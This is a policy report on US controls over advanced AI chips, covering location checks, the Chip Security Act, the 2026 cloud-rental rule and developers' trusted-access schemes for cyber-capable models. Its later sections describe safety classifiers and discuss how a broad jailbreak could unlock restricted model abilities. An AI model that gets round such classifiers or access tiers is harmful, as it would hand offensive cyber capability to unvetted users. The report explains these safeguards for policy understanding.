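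Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could answer for the chip. The signing key must stay in protected hardware inside the chip, because an owner who could copy it could have a computer in Kuala Lumpur sign for a chip in Shanghai. The number must be new each time so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Having a nearby computer pass the number to the real chip doesn't make the chip seem closer, because the signal still has to travel the whole distance.

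The landmarks have to be trustworthy too, because someone who controls one can falsify its timings. A mistake about a landmark's position can also mislead. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), one of 169 measuring points reported a reply faster than light could have travelled from its registered location. Most likely, someone had registered the wrong location, and comparison with the other points exposed the error.

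### What works today

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the delay test has worked on Nvidia's H100. They cite an estimate that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest annual cost is less than twice the price of the 27 servers Greg Lui allegedly bought in one order.

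Researchers have also tried to identify individual chips without using a stored key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) describes running a test of about three seconds on 24 rented H200s, 480 times in all. Results from the same chip were usually much closer to each other than to those from other chips, though repeated runs on one chip occasionally varied a lot. These results are promising, but 24 chips is a very small sample for a system that might have to tell hundreds of thousands apart, and the trial tested chips' identity more than their location.

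The main commercial system is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which the company introduced in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a small program on its servers that sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, the program collects information on power use, temperature, performance, faults and software versions. It can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. This check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it does not cover the H100s and H200s in many of the smuggling cases.

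Nvidia's technical introduction covers inventory and integrity but does not describe a location test. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has developed software that uses network delay to estimate where chips are, and that Fleet Intelligence gathers the locations of individual chips. It adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

The program was voluntary at first. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. By November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring South-East Asian cloud companies to use it if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.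 TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect equipment after delivery, but that the company has not said what happens to a customer that refuses.

On 3 December Huang told senators that the software helps "detect and prevent chip smuggling", Global Times (2026) reported. This is the seller's own claim, and nobody appears to have published an independent test. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, about a ninth of the number that BIS approved for China in six months. A smuggler will probably not install it, so it would be most useful if someone regularly compared the chips that report through it with the serial numbers of all the chips Nvidia has sold. The new requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a property company that buys servers could presumably avoid it.

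### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of check on chips after delivery. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it has changed considerably since. The first version, *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Huizenga's office, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. By July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted regular on-site audits, or certificates from US-headquartered companies that keep secure control of their chips.

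The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate by Congress's budget office, says the approved version could include audits, legal attestations or location trackers. It expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million over six years. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding to the annual defence bill a version that would begin with a study of which mechanisms can reliably reveal diversion.

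By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed from lawmakers to be included in the final text. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. As of 4 December, Congress still had to pass the defence bill for the act to become law. The act's chances are good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

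Tracking is more reliable than inventory monitoring because a signed reply from a chip is hard to fake, while an inventory depends on the person counting, as the dispute over Megaspeed suggests. If the final rules let companies choose between the two, many will probably prefer inventory monitoring.

### Objections to chips that report

Nvidia's industry group used to argue that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. That argument is harder to defend now that Nvidia requires its customers to use tracking software. The company can still reasonably say that a cooperative customer's chips are much easier to locate than a smuggler's.

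Security is a more serious worry. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. The argument is strong against remote shutdown, since anyone who stole that power could disable chips used by hospitals and power companies as well as those held by smugglers. It is much weaker against a location check, which only has to sign a number. Fleet Intelligence cannot change or disable a chip, and outsiders can inspect the code that customers install. Still, any software that answers messages from outside is another possible target for attackers.

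Privacy depends on how much data the system collects. A delay test alone reveals which chip responded and roughly how far away it is. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also records how heavily the chips are working. Some customers may not want Nvidia to have that information, because it runs its own cloud service. A system designed only for export control could leave it out.

Foreign customers may also distrust chips that the US government can track. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking. Nvidia denied having any backdoors. China's complaint is weak evidence of what other buyers think, because Beijing also wants companies to buy Chinese chips. But Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether buyers in the rest of the world would distrust such chips too, and a government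 in Malaysia or Brazil could fear that a tracking system will later be used to shut chips off. Publishing the system's code helps more with the fear of backdoors than with the fear of a later shut-off. Offering faster licences to buyers who accept tracking might be more persuasive.

Tracking also does little about chips that have already been smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (CSET and Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The new owners of those chips have no reason to install a tracking update. Supporters can reply that chips age quickly, so requiring tracking on new ones would cover most of the valuable stock within a few years.

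Chips that stay offline are the hardest to verify because they cannot respond to a landmark server. Much diversion begins while chips are in crates or warehouses, where they cannot respond either. Some lawful owners, such as banks and defence companies, also have legitimate reasons to keep machines off the internet. If 2% of a million tracked chips do not respond on a given day, inspectors have 20,000 to explain. Waiting helps narrow the list, because repaired chips come back online and diverted ones usually don't, and inspectors could visit owners who need to stay offline.

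A stricter option would be to make each chip stop working unless it regularly renews a permit. This would remove most of the advantage of keeping a chip offline, but it is a form of remote shut-off, with all the dangers Nvidia describes. If governments reject shut-off, a diverted chip can keep working offline, and they must rely on people to notice that it is missing.

### Checking what a chip computes

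Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using a chip or for what. If a Beijing company rents chips in Malaysia, the check will correctly place them in Malaysia. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying a chip's location and verifying its use as separate research problems.

Some researchers want chips to produce evidence of how they are used. A protected part of the chip might keep a signed record of its calculations, which an inspector could compare with what the owner declared. A more ambitious proposal is the FlexHEG, a secure processor attached to an AI chip that could enforce rules on the chip's use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because it could enforce the rules wherever the chip was.

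This work is much less mature than location checking. The same report rated delay-based tracking as highly feasible within two to four years, but expressed more doubt that existing hardware could support stronger controls. H100s appear to have some protection against owners reinstalling old firmware (the chip's built-in software), but it is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be needed. The integrity check in Fleet Intelligence confirms that a chip is genuine and correctly configured, but does not show what program it is running.

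Better hardware may not reveal what a chip is being used for. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, whether the model reads medical scans or helps design a weapon. A record of these calculations might distinguish a huge training run from thousands of small jobs, which would help enforce limits on computing power. But working out what the calculations are for would usually require access to the data or the model, which lawful customers have good reasons to keep private.

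## Renting computing power across borders

A location check doesn't detect when a company in Beijing rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia. For most purposes, renting the chips is as good as owning them, because the company can send its software and data to the data centre over the internet, run the job and download the result, which may be a finished AI model.

US export rules did not clearly cover cross-border rentals of computing power until November 2026. Friling Law's *When Digital Access Becomes An Export* (2026) explains that the rules define an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country, or a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. A remote login can therefore be an export if it lets someone read a controlled chip design. But someone who rents a finished chip receives no hardware and learns nothing about how to make it, so BIS long advised that providing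 computing capacity was not an export.

The headquarters test of October 2023 left it unclear whether renting computing power to Chinese companies required a licence. The test required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review (2026) points out that the text did not expressly apply this phrase to a data centre that keeps the chips and delivers only their computing power. Many companies concluded that renting was lawful. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced US AI chips, partly because data centres there were serving Chinese tenants.

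### What a cloud provider can see

A company that rents out chips learns more about its customers than a company that sells chips, because the relationship continues. It knows who pays, which chips they use, how many and for how long. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic. It usually can't see the customer's data, code or model, since contracts and encryption protect them.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider can tell whether a job is training a model or running one without reading the customer's content. Chips that train a large model together exchange results after every step, so traffic inside the data centre is heavy and regular for weeks. A model that answers the public's questions produces more traffic with the outside world, which rises and falls with the time of day.

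The other is how much computation the job has used, which is roughly

number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the job achieves. The provider knows the first three and can estimate the fourth. For 758 H100s over 90 days, a guess of 25% to 50% gives between 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is accurate enough to distinguish a large training run from a small one, though not to show what the model is for. A customer with something to hide can also generate dummy traffic or break a job into pieces, at some cost in speed.

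How much a company sees also depends on what it rents out.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | What the landlord or provider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation (space, power and cooling) | The tenant | The tenant's name, its electricity use and its outside traffic |
| Whole servers | The provider | Also the type and number of chips, the hours and the traffic between servers |
| Managed cloud service | The provider | Also how busy the chips are, and sometimes which software runs on them |

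Colocation is the hardest case because the tenant may be a cloud company with its own customers, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). He adds that most operators in Malaysia have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Metering electricity doesn't help much either, because the 95 servers needed to hold 758 H100s draw about one megawatt at full load, which is easy to overlook in a building that uses 50 megawatts.

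### Proposals to make providers check their customers

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require cloud providers to identify their largest customers. Providers would check anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that it covered developers of the most advanced models and few other customers.

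They also argued that controls on renting can be more precise than controls on chips. A provider can limit a customer's computing power or suspend it at any time, whereas a chip in Shanghai cannot be controlled this way. On this view, a licensed rental in Malaysia could be safer for the United States than a licensed sale to China.

Heim and colleagues went further and proposed four roles for providers: securing the models on their machines, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. For example, if a customer declared it was running a small model but the traffic looked like a huge training run, the provider could ask for an explanation and cut the customer off if it got none.

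This would give cloud companies a policing role and access to commercially sensitive information about firms that may also be their competitors. Customers who dislike the scrutiny could move to a provider in a country without such rules, which is why both papers call for international cooperation. The technical claims also need testing on real customers, because methods that recognise a typical training run may miss one that somebody has disguised.

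### The 2024 proposal and the 2025 guidance

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

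The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to hide where their attacks came from. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added the requirement for reports on model training.

Smaller companies had particular reason to worry about the cost. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from i2Coalition, a trade body for cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, noted that most of the group's members were small or medium-sized. If an identity check costs $10, it uses up two months' revenue from a customer who rents a $5-a-month web server, but it is a trivial expense for a customer who pays about $36,000 a day to rent 758 H100s at $2 an hour each. The identity requirement covered ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so it would have applied to many customers with small bills.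 Egan and Heim's threshold would have avoided most of this cost, but it would also have missed the hackers who prompted the first order.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on model training. He left his own 2021 order in place, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule under it.

BIS issued guidance on training AI models in May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement about suppliers to cloud companies that train models for businesses headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS said that this work raises a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It warned that a foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting such uses could be added to the Entity List. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department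 Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) adds that the guidance applied to Americans who knowingly support such training.

The guidance did not ban renting to Chinese companies outright. If a Chinese tenant said it was building a shopping assistant, for example, and the provider believed this, the provider could resolve the red flag and continue renting to the company.

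### Section 744.24

The rule of 19 November 2026 added section 744.24 to the EAR. The section requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the sender knows they will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP. A restricted company here is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a restricted country. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

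Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 2,000 H100s. It rents 500 of them to a Chinese retailer that is building a chatbot. Their aggregate TPP is 7.9 million, which is below the limit. A year later, the data centre wants to rent another 300 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing bank. The subsidiary counts towards the limit because its parent is Chinese. The two tenancies together come to 12.7 million, so the data centre needs a licence before it can rent to the subsidiary.

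Changing how AI chips are used can require a licence even if the chips arrived lawfully and stay where they are, because the change counts as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn buyers about this requirement.

The example assumes that BIS adds the two tenancies together. The National Law Review quotes wording that refers to "companies", which supports this reading, but Katten describes the limit as applying to "a company". If each tenant had its own limit, the data centre could serve any number of Chinese customers with 700 chips each. Operators would be wise to assume the stricter reading until BIS clarifies this. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

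An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several of its own sites, because the rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centres". These share resources and balance workloads as a single system. A digital link is enough, so they can be in different countries.

Customers outside the restricted countries also trigger the requirement if they use the computing power to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Otherwise a Chinese company could hire a Singapore firm to rent the chips and train a model on its behalf. But the category of supplying models is very broad. A Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s and sells its chatbot to hundreds of firms could be covered if a few of them are Chinese. A developer that publishes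 open-weight models, which anyone in China can download, might be covered too.

#### What the seller has to find out

A chip seller needs information about a data centre's customers as well as the data centre itself. BIS expects the seller to obtain the results of the data centre's customer checks, including any direct or indirect ownership by people or companies in restricted countries. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping.

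This gives data centres a strong reason to keep good records, because they may be unable to buy chips without them. It is less useful against a data centre that lies. Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, allegedly had false leases ready for anyone who asked, and a false list of tenants would be easier to make. A seller could compare the list with evidence that is harder to fake, such as payment records or the volume of network traffic to China.

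#### Existing tenants and recommender systems

A data centre that already provides restricted companies with computing power above the limit has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every few years, but less so for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

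The rule excludes computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products or content, such as those in an online shop or video app. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier has made. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content don't qualify. Katten warns that the rule's introduction contradicts this exclusion, because under the introduction operators serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

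Even if the exclusion survives, it will be hard to enforce. The data centre operator has to know that the customer uses the chips *exclusively* for recommendations, but usually can't see what they are computing. A video company could recommend clips during the day and train a language model at night. The change in network traffic might reveal the training, if the operator looks for it.

#### Data centres inside the United States

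Section 744.24 covers exports, as well as transfers within foreign countries. A chip in Virginia has not left the United States, so the National Law Review concludes that the section does not apply to renting its computing power. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent more than 758 H100s in Virginia without the licence it would need to rent them in Malaysia.

US authorities can search a data centre in Virginia and order it to hand over its records, but a 2024 proposal to make American providers identify their foreign customers is not in force. Providers must still obey sanctions law and the rules on supporting weapons programmes.

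### How much computing power the limit allows

The limit of about 758 H100s corresponds to 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s. To see what a customer could do with this, one can convert the 12 million into operations per second. TPP includes the bit length, so for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, one divides by 16:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.

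There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days. If the job achieves 40% of peak speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job, the total is

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. A customer at the limit could do about a tenth of that training in 90 days and would need more than two years to complete it. Developers of today's leading models use much more computing power than GPT-4 required, so nobody could match them with 758 H100s.

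But the limit is high enough to train a useful model. V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 758 chips this would take about five months, though the figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which also needed chips. Developers have since found ways to get more from each operation, and 8-bit arithmetic can nearly double the speed.

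The limit applies to the rate of computing, not the total. A customer that rents 700 H100s for three years needs no licence, while one that rents 7,000 for a month does, although the first uses more than three times as many chip-hours. The rule is simpler to apply this way because an operator can count chips without keeping a running total for each customer. It also suits a policy that mainly aims to slow the largest training runs. It is less suitable for stopping a user who is willing to run a small but dangerous project slowly.

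WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice as much without a licence. However, a ban on larger rentals may lead some customers who lose access to turn to smugglers. As the National Law Review observes, a Chinese company had little reason to smuggle chips if it could apparently rent them lawfully in a nearby country. Case-by-case licensing could prevent some of this smuggling if BIS approves rentals to low-risk customers, but approval may be rare.

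### Renting from several providers

A customer can get around the limit by renting from several unconnected providers. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten such providers would have 7,000 chips with an aggregate TPP of 111 million, more than nine times the limit, but each provider would see a customer below the limit.

These chips would be less useful than 7,000 chips in one building. Training a single large model normally requires very fast connections between chips, though newer methods need much less communication. If the customer connects the sites itself, the sites might become "linked data centres", but the operators may never find out. Many other jobs need no connection between sites. The customer could run ten copies of a finished model, try out ten designs for a new one or generate training data at every site.

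Providers could share information to find customers who spread their rentals across several providers. Each would send a clearing house the name of the customer's ultimate parent and the amount of computing power it rents. If three providers each reported 5 million for the same parent, the clearing house would add these up and tell the providers that the customer had passed 12 million. It wouldn't have to name the other providers, so competitors would learn fairly little about each other's business.

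Malaysia is planning a law that could contribute to this. The Straits Times reports that the law will require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many controlled chips they import. Tan suggests a confidential reporting channel, so that the authorities can find affected facilities without exposing commercial secrets. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, also asks the United States to tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips. A Malaysian register would still not cover the customer's tenancies in Thailand or Brazil.

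Identifying the parent company is harder. A company that rents through ten shell companies with ten nominee owners would appear in the register as ten unrelated customers. Providers could look for other connections, such as payments from the same account or logins from the same address, but sharing this data raises more serious privacy concerns. The scheme would work best for large companies that rent under their own names.

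Section 744.24 counts access at one data centre or a linked group, so the ten rentals, which are unconnected and each below the limit, seem to comply. Even a perfect register would not make them illegal. To restrict them, BIS would probably have to change the rule, or use its power to notify particular companies that they need a licence.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS takes its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. WilmerHale questions whether the act supports every part of the new rule, because a data centre that provides computing power is supplying a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.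 The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current session ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

An agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it already has. BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. That description fits some parts of the rule better than others. The rule follows established practice when it covers a seller who ships a chip knowing that the buyer will put it to a forbidden use, because BIS has controlled exports by end use for decades. BIS's position is also fairly strong when a data centre takes on a new Chinese tenant, because a change of end use within a foreign country already counts as a transfer.

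The rule's legal basis is weakest when a data centre keeps serving an existing tenant, because nobody ships anything and the use doesn't change. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. This may be why BIS threatens these operators with future export restrictions rather than a fine.

Officials may also have disagreed about whether to issue the rule. WilmerHale sees a sign of this in BIS's announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

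It may be some time before a court resolves this. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on challenging agency rules, and a foreign data centre operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next chips has a good commercial reason not to sue the agency that licenses them.

### Whether earlier rentals were already unlawful

Under BIS's reading of the 2023 headquarters test, a rental before November 2026 would also be unlawful if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

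This older test has no minimum size, so it covers some arrangements that section 744.24 does not. A Chinese company that rents 60 of the 100 chips in a small data centre is far below 12 million TPP but uses more than half of the total. If it rents 40,000 of 100,000 chips, only section 744.24 covers the arrangement.

The 2023 wording can be read this way. If an operator buys chips only to serve one Chinese tenant, it is natural to say that the chips are for that tenant. But BIS's own conduct suggested a different reading. It had advised that computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a new law to cover remote access. In May 2025 it called training models for Chinese companies a red flag, although under its current reading some of those arrangements were already illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past rentals contestable, and The Straits Times' *Singapore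 studying new US rules on AI chip exports* states that such rentals were not illegal before 16 November.

The claim puts some data centre operators at risk whether or not they apply for a licence by February. Applicants have to describe their current tenants, which may give BIS evidence of what it considers a past violation. Operators that don't apply risk losing access to chips. Katten recommends that companies in this position speak to a lawyer before they report themselves to BIS.

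### First reactions in Asia

Singapore and Malaysia responded cautiously. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring how to secure "trusted access" for them. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that a government spokesperson called the country a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

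Malaysia said it would comply with the US rules. According to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, Johari told data-centre operators to follow the rules but also wanted Washington to clarify how they apply to services for third parties. His ministry doesn't yet know which Chinese customers the country's data centres have, so it cannot tell how many of its 117 approved projects the February deadline affects.

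The rule could hurt Malaysia more than its neighbours. Data centres and cloud services made up over a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower. This is CIMB's worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, played down the danger, arguing that Western companies dominate the large data centres and mostly use them for their own needs.

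Individual operators may suffer much more than these national figures suggest. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects companies with Chinese links to face months of delay on new projects. He adds that lenders will wait if a borrower can't tell them when its chips will arrive. Businesses that rent from American cloud companies should be less affected, because those companies don't need the new country licences for Singapore and its neighbours. This gives American providers an advantage in the region, though section 744.24 still applies to their foreign data centres if they serve restricted companies above the limit.

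Moroses (2026) reports in *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* that the Chinese government said the rule went against the consensus between the two countries' leaders. Beijing could also make compliance risky for companies that do business in China. Okun and Viterale write in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that in May 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce warned that companies applying US restrictions on Huawei's chips could violate its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If Beijing took the same view of the new rule, a Singapore data centre that turned away a Chinese tenant to satisfy BIS could face penalties in China.

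## Deciding who may use a hosted AI model

A company that rents out chips usually can't see what its tenants compute. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor and restrict its use more easily, because every request goes to machines the developer controls. It decides who may open an account and from which countries, how much each account may use, and which version of the model answers each request. For example, it might let the full model help someone build a website, but refuse a request for help breaking into one or send that request to a weaker model.

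The developer can also withdraw the model very quickly. On 12 June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison was sending a greeting about once a minute to Claude Fable 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic. He logged a normal reply at 18:57:59 Pacific time, but his next attempt, at 18:59:00, returned an error message with an instruction to use an older model (Willison, 2026).

### Country and ownership

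Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its products in China. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that Anthropic also barred companies based in Russia, North Korea and Iran. A developer can enforce a country rule by checking where a customer connects from and where a bank issued their card. But users can route their connection through another country, and a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary can pass both checks because it is located in Singapore.

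In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban to organisations controlled from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that such companies might use Claude's answers to train competing models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called this the first public move by a major US AI company to block customers because of foreign ownership, and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

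The rule resembles the suspended Affiliates Rule but is wider because it covers every company headquartered in an unsupported region, not just those on a government list. Its numerical test is slightly narrower. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned would pass, although Anthropic could still refuse it if the Chinese partner had control. The rule is only a term of service, so a company that breaks it risks losing its account but not a government fine.

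The rule is probably hard to enforce. A provider can learn almost nothing about who owns a company from an email address and a bank card, and the shell-company experiments suggest that a determined customer could get papers showing a different owner. The rule should work best against large companies with well-known parent companies, which are also likely to spend the most.

### Payment and identity

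A card payment links an account to someone a bank has already checked, but that person may not be the one using the model. Developers can tolerate this for ordinary use. They ask for much more than a card payment when a customer wants abilities they withhold from the public, and so far they have done this mainly in cybersecurity.

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026 with an automated identity check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to do more to prove they defend computer systems. According to SecurityBrief US, the expansion was meant to cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

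An organisation that applies must describe itself, its existing relationship with OpenAI and the work it plans to do. The person applying then goes through a government ID check. OpenAI may also ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities. It warns that signing a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

An ID check confirms that a real person applied, but that person may be applying on someone else's behalf. OpenAI has therefore also tried to control who uses the account afterwards. Since 1 September, it has required individuals in the scheme to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a bought or stolen password is not enough to get in. The owner could still lend someone the key, but could not easily share it with hundreds of strangers.

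### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Harmful cybersecurity requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones by their content alone. A bank's security team and a criminal gang might both ask a model to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an intruder can use, in the same banking software. Answering both requests would help the gang, but refusing both would leave the bank less protected, so trusted access makes the developer's decision depend on who is asking.

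Anthropic releases the same underlying model to the public as Fable and, with fewer restrictions, to vetted organisations as Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that much of the difference comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. When they block a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead.

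OpenAI both relaxes the safeguards on some of its general models for approved customers and trains separate cybersecurity models that the public can't use. These are now part of a programme called Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for more advanced security testing.

These designs fail in different ways. Fable account holders use the same model as Mythos customers, so a broad enough jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards) could give the public many of Mythos's abilities. Anthropic said in June that nobody had found such a jailbreak for Fable 5. Outsiders can't jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber without first getting access to it, but this is only a partial advantage because OpenAI's public general model, GPT-6 Astra, is also very capable.

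Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would limit the most advanced features to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that the public version will review and patch code but will not write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show how an intruder could use a flaw. By the end of November, OpenAI had given organisations in the Red tier access to Astra with fewer refusals.

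In October Anthropic merged its main trusted-access schemes, including Project Glasswing, which had given selected organisations early access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three tiers that replaced them. The table compares the tiers with Daybreak. A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its own systems to find weaknesses.

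| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and similar work, with fewer refusals on some models | Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation also has Red approval |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals can't apply | Advanced security testing, with fewer refusals on Astra, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
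| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Malware analysis, incident investigation, checking vulnerabilities | Simulated attacks |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Company and government red teams, security testing firms; no individuals | Authorised simulated attacks | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
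| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | The fewest blocks | Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, while Red Team reviews may take a few weeks. Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier without a new review for the models they already use.

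### How much each tier unlocks

Both developers have tested how much difference the tiers make. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages, with five attempts at each. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the results:

- Without trusted access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
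- With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded.
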